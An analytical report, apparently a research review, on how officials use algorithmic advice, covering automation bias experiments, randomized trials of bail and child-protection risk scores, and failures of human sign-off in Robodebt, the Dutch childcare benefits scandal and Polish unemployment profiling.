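Even a bad chatbot helps caseworkers with hard questions, because they rarely know the answers themselves, but on easy questions it has to be right about 80% of the time to avoid making them less accurate. A chatbot that the company Nava built for such caseworkers answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. That is only slightly above the threshold, though the chatbot may well do better on easy questions than on the rest.

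The break-even figures rest on the assumption that people treat a suggestion the same way regardless of the chatbot's overall quality. That was roughly true in this trial. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

The result for easy questions is the least certain, and it rests on four questions. Gosciak and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy from 75% to 30% as about two-thirds, although it is closer to three-fifths. They also classified a question as easy if the control group did well on it, then used the same group as the baseline. Some questions probably counted as easy because a few caseworkers guessed correctly by luck, which would exaggerate the fall.

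Gosciak and colleagues conclude that, as chatbots improve, unused correct advice becomes a much larger problem than wrong advice. This is right for the total number of errors, since a chatbot that is 98% accurate gives few wrong suggestions to follow. But an applicant can still be harmed when a caseworker who knew the rule drops it because of the chatbot. The suggestions also saved no time in the trial (a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without), and results may be worse in real use, because a caseworker would first have to type a good question.

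### Dutch officials who mostly ignored the score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found far less deference in three experiments that used a hypothetical machine-learning score rather than a chatbot. Participants played members of a Dutch school board that could keep two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which source to believe. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had.

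| Participants | Let the lowest-scoring teacher go: algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. The civil servants took part in February 2021, just after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the fraud-detection algorithm had used nationality as one of its criteria. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and not significant.

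The researchers tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, and found no sign that they do. This is a narrower question than whether people follow bad advice. The school board's decision had no correct answer, and the researchers told participants that the score was 95% accurate, so the experiment can't show whether a participant who overrode it was sensibly independent or averse to algorithms.

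Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment they gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Participants of Dutch descent let her go in 8.6% of cases when the name was Dutch and 12.3% when it was Moroccan. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts evidence in the predicted direction alone. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score (6.2% against 12.9%). For the algorithm's score, the rates were 10.6% and 11.6%.

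This finding did not replicate with the civil servants, who were less likely to let the teacher with the Moroccan name go (5.0% against 8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. They accept that the civil servants may instead have wanted to look unprejudiced, since a panel linked to the government had invited them. Under either explanation, the result doesn't show what officials would do without a recent scandal and with nobody watching.

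Other studies offer some support. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that Green and Chen, in two 2019 papers, asked laypeople to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with or without a statistical risk score. Participants followed the score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk, and Stevenson found a similar pattern among judges in Kentucky. None of these researchers compared the score with equivalent advice from a human expert, so their results don't show that an algorithm makes this bias worse. In another experiment with laypeople, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, a risk score hardly changed people's decisions, even when they heard how accurate it was.

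### Different rates from the same decisions

Some of the disagreement between experiments is a matter of arithmetic. The knee-scan readings that Campagner and colleagues counted can produce at least four rates of "over-reliance". Radiologists dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times, which is:

- 1.4% of all 1,548 readings;
- 7% of the 306 readings in which the AI was wrong;
- 9% of the 223 readings in which the AI was wrong and the radiologist had started out right.

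The last of these is close to a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology. Counting every reading in which the AI and the final decision were both wrong gives 34%, but in most of those readings the radiologist was wrong before seeing the AI's answer and so had no correct judgement to abandon.

The choice of denominator matters just as much when measuring how often people wrongly reject advice. Radiologists kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice in 15% of all readings, but in 84% of the readings where they were initially wrong and the AI was right.

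The West Point study's headline rate mixes these cases. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in 2025 and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

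Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI gave wrong advice in the easier trials, members of the public followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, the unadjusted rates were 9.0% and 3.9%. These are lower because the AI's advice was correct in roughly half of those trials, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them.

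The study's figures for rejecting correct advice are much higher, at 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion is the more common problem. These figures are probably inflated. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their analysis seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice. The 702 members of the public did five easier trials each, about 45% of them with AI advice, which gives about 1,580 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 520, and the analysis includes 516. If so, a participant who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

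The difference between the groups on wrong advice is more solid, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain it, but say they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public and were much better at the task. They got 77% of practice answers right, against 52% for the public, and guessing would have got 50%.

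Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst, which fits the first two Dutch experiments. Labelling a bare recommendation as an algorithm's seems to matter little. The source may matter more when advisers can argue for their recommendations. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, where both kinds of adviser could make their case in conversation, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

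### Effort, knowledge and stakes

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extra work makes people accept more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment in its discussion of automation bias. In it, 2,784 online workers were asked to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models make, and presented them as AI output. Some workers only had to mark the wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

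The workers with the extra task flagged fewer figures. They accepted more wrong ones, consistent with the effort explanation, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the researchers found no difference in their statistical analysis. Measuring only one type of error would have made the extra task look harmful or beneficial, depending on which type was measured.

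Workers' attitudes towards AI mattered more. Those who disliked AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate, even though they also rejected more correct figures. This evidence doesn't justify hiring sceptics, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. A worker who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, and one who accepted every figure would have scored 43%. If the AI were right nine times in ten, rejecting everything would score 10% and accepting everything would score 90%.

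Workers in this experiment could seem too trusting on one table and too distrustful on another, probably largely because they lacked knowledge. They caught 82% of misprints, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. One table had a correct figure, but recognizing this required understanding a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

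This also helps explain why the caseworkers' results differed from the Dutch participants'. The school board members had the contrary evidence in front of them, in a sentence or two of plain language they could use without effort, while the caseworkers had to remember the rule. An officer who sees the dismissal letter beside the software's recommendation is like the school board members. If he sees only the software's summary, he is closer to the caseworkers, and how often he defers will depend on what he happens to know.

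Higher stakes somewhat reduce people's reliance on wrong machine advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure visual details in films, chosen so that a language model would nearly always be wrong. In one of their five experiments, people without AI got 28% of the answers right and declined to answer 17% of the time. With AI available, they got 10% right and declined 1% of the time, while their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked for advice a little less often, and those with AI got 17% right, compared with 33% for those without it.

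Beck and colleagues found no effect from a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers. These are small sums, and officials might take more care when their careers are at stake. But the loss of "I don't know" answers is worrying for an office that should often respond to a disputed claim by asking for more evidence.

Expertise may also protect people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many experiments with strong automation bias used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. Studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker bias or none. The SNAP caseworkers are a partial counterexample. They had four years' experience on average and still gave up answers they would probably have got right, though they said only about half the questions resembled their daily work.

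Familiarity with AI does not steadily reduce deference. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports on a survey of 9,000 adults, from which the West Point study drew its public sample. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, and levelled off only among those with the most experience. A short introductory course could therefore leave some officials more deferential than before.

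## What happened when judges and public agencies used algorithms in real cases?

Laboratory researchers know the right answer to each question they set, but courts and agencies find out only some of the answers. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can observe whether he would have come back to court if released. Officials' own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, which researchers call the selective labels problem. It also affects child protection offices, which learn most about the families they visit, and tax offices, which find evasion only where they audit.

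Researchers can't simply fill the gaps with the outcomes of similar people, because officials know things that aren't in the data. Suppose two defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record, and the judge jails one of them after hearing that he threatened a witness. If researchers assume that he would have behaved like the one who was released, they treat the judge's information as worthless and make the software look better than it is. Officials may also have aims that aren't built into the software. Judges consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of a new offence when they sentence someone, so a long sentence for a low-risk offender isn't necessarily a failed prediction.

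### Simple scores and a promising simulation

Almost all the evidence from courts concerns simple statistical scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in bail, sentencing and parole, mostly from the United States. They found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. In an earlier review they cite, six pretrial tools had AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who later misbehaves than to a randomly chosen one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Current language models can read police reports and hearing transcripts, which these tools can't, so the court results don't measure what current AI could do.

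Much of the hope for better tools goes back to a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. Because the court had assigned cases to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others, the researchers could use defendants whom lenient judges had released to estimate how similar defendants in jail would have behaved if released. In the simulation, crime (mostly missed court dates) fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

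The judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of a minor offense and jailing low-risk people accused of a serious one. Even a model that merely imitated the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it left out some of their inconsistency.

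But the study compared the model alone with judges who hadn't seen its predictions, so it couldn't show what judges would do with them.

### A randomized trial of a bail score

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomized trial of a pretrial score in real hearings. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for either a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or cash bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain that court staff gave the judge a printout of the score and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes the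 lawyers added details about the person's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% of cases after seeing it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show how much the recommendations influenced decisions, because the judge usually agreed with them even without seeing them.

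Whether the decisions improved is harder to establish. Court records show when a judge was too lenient and gave a signature bond to someone who went on to commit a crime, but not when a judge was too severe and demanded cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The randomization provides a way around this problem, as the counts published by Imai and colleagues can illustrate.

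| Decision and outcome | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Let q be the share of all arrested people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows q, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Without the score, 52.4% of people got a signature bond and committed no new crime, so the share who needlessly got cash bail, an error of severity, is q − 52.4%. With the score, it is q − 53.1%. The difference doesn't depend on q, so errors of severity were 0.7 percentage points lower with the score. Errors of leniency also fell, by 1.1 points. The total reduction is 1.7 points, calculated from unrounded figures.

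A difference that small could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval from these counts extends about seven points in either direction, so the counts can't rule out that the score made decisions somewhat better or worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for the characteristics of the people arrested. They found no significant change in errors about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes, and describe their estimates as relatively precise.

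They also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the formula automatically, but they could only calculate a range because the county never did. The formula alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. For missed court dates, they could conclude that the judge did better overall only if an unnecessary cash bail decision counts at least 1.63 times as heavily as a wrong release. For violent crime, a weight of 0.35 was enough. They could not conclude that the formula did better at any weight they tried. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same recorded facts and a short instruction.

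Some of the formula's extra errors may come from where its designers set the threshold. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A formula that ranked defendants the same way but used a more lenient threshold would have recommended cash bail for fewer people who didn't need it.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the report on the full trial, suggests that the score also ranked defendants poorly, since people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. The score did change decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But the share of defendants who committed a new crime didn't differ significantly (28% with the score and 27% without it), and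 neither did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest a second explanation, that bail itself deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on one type of bail but not on another. If so, even perfect predictions could not have reduced crime much in Dane County, although they could have spared people unnecessary cash bail. The trial therefore doesn't show that judges failed to use a good tool.

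Results from places that didn't randomize are harder to interpret. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted the PSA in 2014, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time, and it had already been using a different risk tool.

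### Judges who override well and judges who don't

An average effect near zero can hide large differences between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Judges there see a statistical risk score with a recommendation and often override it.

They compared each judge with the risk score at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the alternative is to release the 80% with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency. If a judge overrides the score only to release more people, the defendants she releases would have the same misconduct rate as those released by score at that higher rate. If she is better than the score at spotting risk, their misconduct rate would be lower.

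Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and the judges differed in how many low-scoring defendants they released. The researchers extended the trend in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate the rate if a judge had released all of them. They got similar results with several ways of extending the trend and with narrower definitions of misconduct.

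The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. When they overrode the score, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, the study covers only 62 judges, so the group that beat the score is about six people.

This conflicts with the Dane County result less than it seems to. The Dane County judge made fewer unnecessary bail decisions than the formula, but the formula was also much stricter. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before comparing. The two tools may also differ in accuracy.

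The better judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, and overrode the score about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how the two groups used information that the score lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. They jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

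Extra information therefore doesn't justify an override unless the official also knows which facts predict the outcome, and most of these judges apparently didn't. A court that wanted to limit overrides to its better judges couldn't pick them by age, politics or years of experience. Having worked in law enforcement might be a warning sign, but it is a weak one because the successful group had only about six judges, so the court would do better to record how each judge's overrides turned out.

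A further difficulty in studying sentencing is that judges may lawfully pursue other aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise work by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) on a score that Virginia introduced to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from its advice. Age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards leniency, but black defendants tended to get longer sentences. In a simulation, always following the advice would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it doesn't account for anything else the judges knew about them. The score's influence on judges weakened over time, although one might expect judges to become more complacent as they get used to a tool.

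### When a recommendation shares the blame

A recommendation can change a decision without giving the official any new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined a June 2011 change in Kentucky's bail system. Judges already received a statistical prediction that rated each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but did not change how risk was calculated.

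Albright compared cases that gained a recommendation with high-risk cases that didn't, before and after the change. Lenient decisions, meaning those without money bail, rose by 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and by about 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

The policy also ordered judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring, so part of the increase could come from the prediction rather than the recommendation. Albright estimated that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this leaves a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions from the recommendation itself in those marginal cases. The increase is relative, so a court that had been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases would now be lenient in about 40. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and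 had no risk factors, though any judge could see without a formula that they were low-risk.

The likely explanation is liability. If a judge releases a man who then commits a crime, the judge takes the blame. If an official tool recommended the release, the judge shares the blame with its designers. Albright's data fit this account better than the theory that judges simply learned something about risk, but they don't include the judges' reasons.

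For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts that use statistical risk scores. One said that judges sometimes cite the score to justify a decision that a victim opposes. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision they wouldn't want to read about the next day. In hearings, judges routinely said they were ruling "despite" a score when it didn't suit them, and gave their own assessment.

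The public hears about crimes committed by defendants whom judges release, but seldom about defendants jailed unnecessarily. An algorithm's recommendation to release therefore protects judges from the criticism they fear most, while a recommendation to detain makes release riskier for them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

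Immigration detention may show a similar effect. Albright reports that Hausman (2024) found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed recommendations to release from a tool it used. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman couldn't tell which change caused the drop.

The liability effect gives considerable power to whoever writes the recommendations. If 20% of a group is predicted to miss court, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for release. In Kentucky, officials could make bail more lenient across the state by adding advice to predictions that judges already had, even though every judge kept full authority to ignore the advice.

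Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that court tools have had modest effects at most, and that there is no sign of over-reliance. They don't discuss Albright's estimate, which doesn't seem modest. The findings may differ partly because the tools' influence fades over time. Esthappan cites a 2018 evaluation by Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support for the tool declined. The wider literature doesn't settle whether the effects are modest. An earlier review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk tools, but more than half had a serious risk of bias.

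### A child protection score that workers didn't simply follow

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) present the most encouraging field result, from a trial they ran at a child protection agency in Colorado. The trial included 4,681 children whom callers had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate, and they send an investigator in about 30% of cases. About 170 workers took part, whereas the first analyses of the Dane County trial covered a single judge.

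The tool was a statistical score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and didn't use the new allegation. Someone read the allegation aloud, a team member looked up the score, and the team then talked until everyone agreed. The screen showed no score for a random half of households. The teams didn't have to consult the tool, but wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

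Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the agency doesn't control. Injury admissions were 21% lower when workers could see the algorithm's score, at about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which just passes the usual 5% test. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them. They found no clear change in repeat reports or in removals of children from their homes, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. When a fault kept workers from seeing a score they had tried to view, the children fared about the same as those in the control group.

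Giving workers the score didn't increase the number of investigations, and it barely changed how likely high-scoring or low-scoring children were to be visited. But workers with the score chose different children within each of those groups. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered somewhat less harm than those that teams without the score decided not to investigate. Investigators, who didn't see the score, found injuries in about 11% of the cases these workers chose, compared with 6% of those chosen without it.

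In their notes, teams with access to the score more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether something in the family had recently changed. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. The workers could already look up almost everything that went into the score. A plausible explanation is that a quick summary of a family's history left them more time to consider what the new allegation meant.

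The score largely removed a racial gap in investigations among children with below-average scores, although critics often fear that such tools will reproduce past discrimination. Without the score, black children in this group were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at similar risk. The trial included only 170 black children, so the exact figures are uncertain. Differences in harm between ethnic and income groups also seemed to shrink, but not by a statistically significant amount.

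Grimon and Mills couldn't test decisions based on the score alone, because state law sometimes requires an investigation whatever a family's history. For example, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no past reports and would therefore get a low score. The researchers instead estimated what such decisions would have led to. They assumed that the agency would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, and sorted the control group by the workers' actual decisions and the decisions this rule would have produced.

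| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Use the observed harm | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Workers did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the observed harm | Use the observed harm |

The top right cell favours the score because the researchers assumed there that cancelling the workers' chosen visits would do no harm. In the bottom left cell, nobody knows how much a visit would have helped, so the researchers tried a range of values. As long as a visit reduces harm by less than one standard deviation, workers with the score did better than the score alone. For comparison, children in foster care differ from other reported children by about half a standard deviation.

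That would be synergy, since workers using the score would do better than either the workers or the score alone. But the difference between workers with the score and the score alone is not statistically significant, so the paper's statement that the combination "would outperform" automation is too confident. The automated rule is also a weak comparison because it ranks families without using what the caller alleged. A system that could read the allegation might do considerably better. The evidence on unequal treatment is stronger. The automated rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own.

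A less drastic policy would require an investigation for the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it. Workers using the tool had apparently already found most of the children whom such a rule would catch.

### Assigning cases and choosing audits

Agencies also use software to organise their own work. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (2026), Ferreira and Cermeño León report an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which had a large backlog of cases against companies. A case expires if the agency doesn't finish it within nine months, or twelve with an extension. The study followed 1,405 cases and 95 legal analysts.

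Managers normally decide which analyst gets which case. For a random group of analysts, the agency replaced the managers' choices with lists from an optimisation program. The program looked for the assignments that would finish the most cases with the available staff, based on estimates of how complex each case was and how long each step would take. It made no predictions about companies. Separately, the agency showed suggested completion dates for a random selection of cases.

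Automatic assignment cut the share of cases that analysts finished on time by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 40%. The suggested dates raised that share by about 4 points, mostly in cases that managers had assigned. Neither change affected the fines or how often companies appealed and won, so the slower analysts don't seem to have been doing more careful work.

Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, but under the program those cases no longer tended to go to them. The program didn't account for who wrote well, understood the mining industry or coped with deadlines, and the agency created the lists before it had hired 34 of the analysts. The program also evened out workloads, so the loss may come partly from giving slower analysts as much work as faster ones. Ferreira and Cermeño León warn that the result applies only to this program in this agency. They didn't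 test a version in which managers could see the program's list and change it.

Tax auditing raises a similar problem. Bachas and colleagues (2025) compared audits selected by inspectors in Senegal with audits selected by a simple, transparent risk score. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite this study, alongside their own work, as evidence that taking away officials' judgement can reduce performance when officials know relevant facts that the data omit. For instance, an inspector may have noticed that a shop with falling declared sales has just built a second warehouse, which a score that uses only tax returns would miss.

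### Why the results differ

Private information helped the social workers and the Peruvian managers but misled most of the bail judges. One difference is that the social workers knew what their score left out. Their training included examples of allegations that required a visit despite a low score, and Grimon and Mills think that keeping the new allegation out of the tool reminded workers that their own judgement was needed. The Peruvian managers saw their analysts at work every day and could learn what each was good at. A bail judge hears a case for a few minutes and seldom learns clearly that a detention was unnecessary.

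The tools also predicted different things, and none predicted exactly what the official needed to know. A bail score estimates how likely someone is to miss court, but not whether cash bail would make them turn up. A child with a score of 20 is at high risk, but the agency had already investigated 30% of such children within the previous year, so another visit might add little. The Colorado workers seem to have used the score as a summary of the past and judged for themselves where a visit would help. If they had treated a high score as an instruction to visit, they would probably have lost some of that benefit.

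Incentives matter most where the public blames one person for one kind of mistake. An elected judge has reason to follow advice that protects against blame, whether or not it is accurate. The Colorado tool gave no explicit recommendation, and workers faced no professional penalty for ignoring it. They also decided as a team, so each worker probably had less need to shift blame to the software.

Group discussion may itself have improved the decisions, since one worker can notice what another has missed. Grimon and Mills found that the score reduced some inequalities more in larger teams, but they couldn't detect whether team size changed its overall effect on harm. The agency hadn't assigned people to teams at random, and every team in the trial had at least two people. To learn how much the discussion contributed, an agency would have to give individuals and teams the same score and the same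 kinds of case.

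## Why has human sign-off failed to stop harmful automated decisions?

Staff in many benefit offices work under worse conditions than the Colorado social workers did. In Australia, the Netherlands and Poland, governments used software that harmed people for years, although officials or tribunals could correct individual cases. Australia and Poland used fixed formulas, and the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model that ranked applications by risk, so none of these systems was a language model.

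### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Some of the alleged debts dated from 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

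Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies for 13 fortnights on benefits and earns nothing. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if she concealed A$1,000 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300 (a simplified rule), she appears to owe A$350 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$4,550, when she owes nothing. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. An expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme wrote in The Conversation that steady earnings were unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours, particularly students.

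Before the scheme, officers normally asked employers for payroll records when the figures didn't match. From 2016, recipients had to do that work through an online system, and sometimes had to find payslips more than five years old. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the software used the average, so people had to disprove debts that no official had assessed.

LSJ, an Australian law magazine, reports that the Department of Social Services warned early in 2015, before the Robodebt scheme began, that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose the planned use of averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

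An independent administrative tribunal also rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method for everyone else. It continued despite heavy public criticism, which APRA dates to the end of 2016, and stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case.

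Over four and a half years the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) gives lower figures, over A$750 million from 381,000 people, because it counts only money the government collected. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Van Rooy classes both the Dutch childcare benefit scandal and Robodebt as full automation, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe the Dutch tax authority's algorithm as a decision aid for officials. The algorithm scored benefit applications by their risk of being wrong, using nationality as one of its criteria, and staff examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who checked an application wasn't told why its score was high.

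An official who checks applications selected by a model could review each one carefully and still take part in discrimination. If the model selects more applications from foreign parents, staff will find more of their mistakes, even if foreign parents make no more mistakes than anyone else. Each finding may be correct, but the selection is biased, and an official who sees one file at a time can't detect that.

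The authority's reading of the law determined the consequences of a mistake. A parent who couldn't prove she had paid her own small share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Without needing the model, investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency.

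A lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament kept the cases in public view. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which criticized the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the compensation scheme has since recognized many more.

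### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted every registered unemployed person into one of three profiles. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised work, while those in profile III could get almost none. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, puts the shares at 2% in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

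Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the software took eight facts from existing records, including age and sex, and a counsellor entered answers to 16 more questions during an interview. Each answer carried points, and the totals determined the recommended profile. The counsellor could accept the recommendation without explanation, but had to type a justification to change it, and the system recorded the change for the ministry to inspect.

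Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. A later study by the same researchers, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), puts the share below 4%. Counsellors had little time for each case. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes.

The override rate isn't quite proof of rubber-stamping, the formal approval of a machine's output without independent assessment, because counsellors also influenced the result through the answers they entered. The 22 listed obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if she thought it was hygiene. These choices affected the score but never appeared as overrides.

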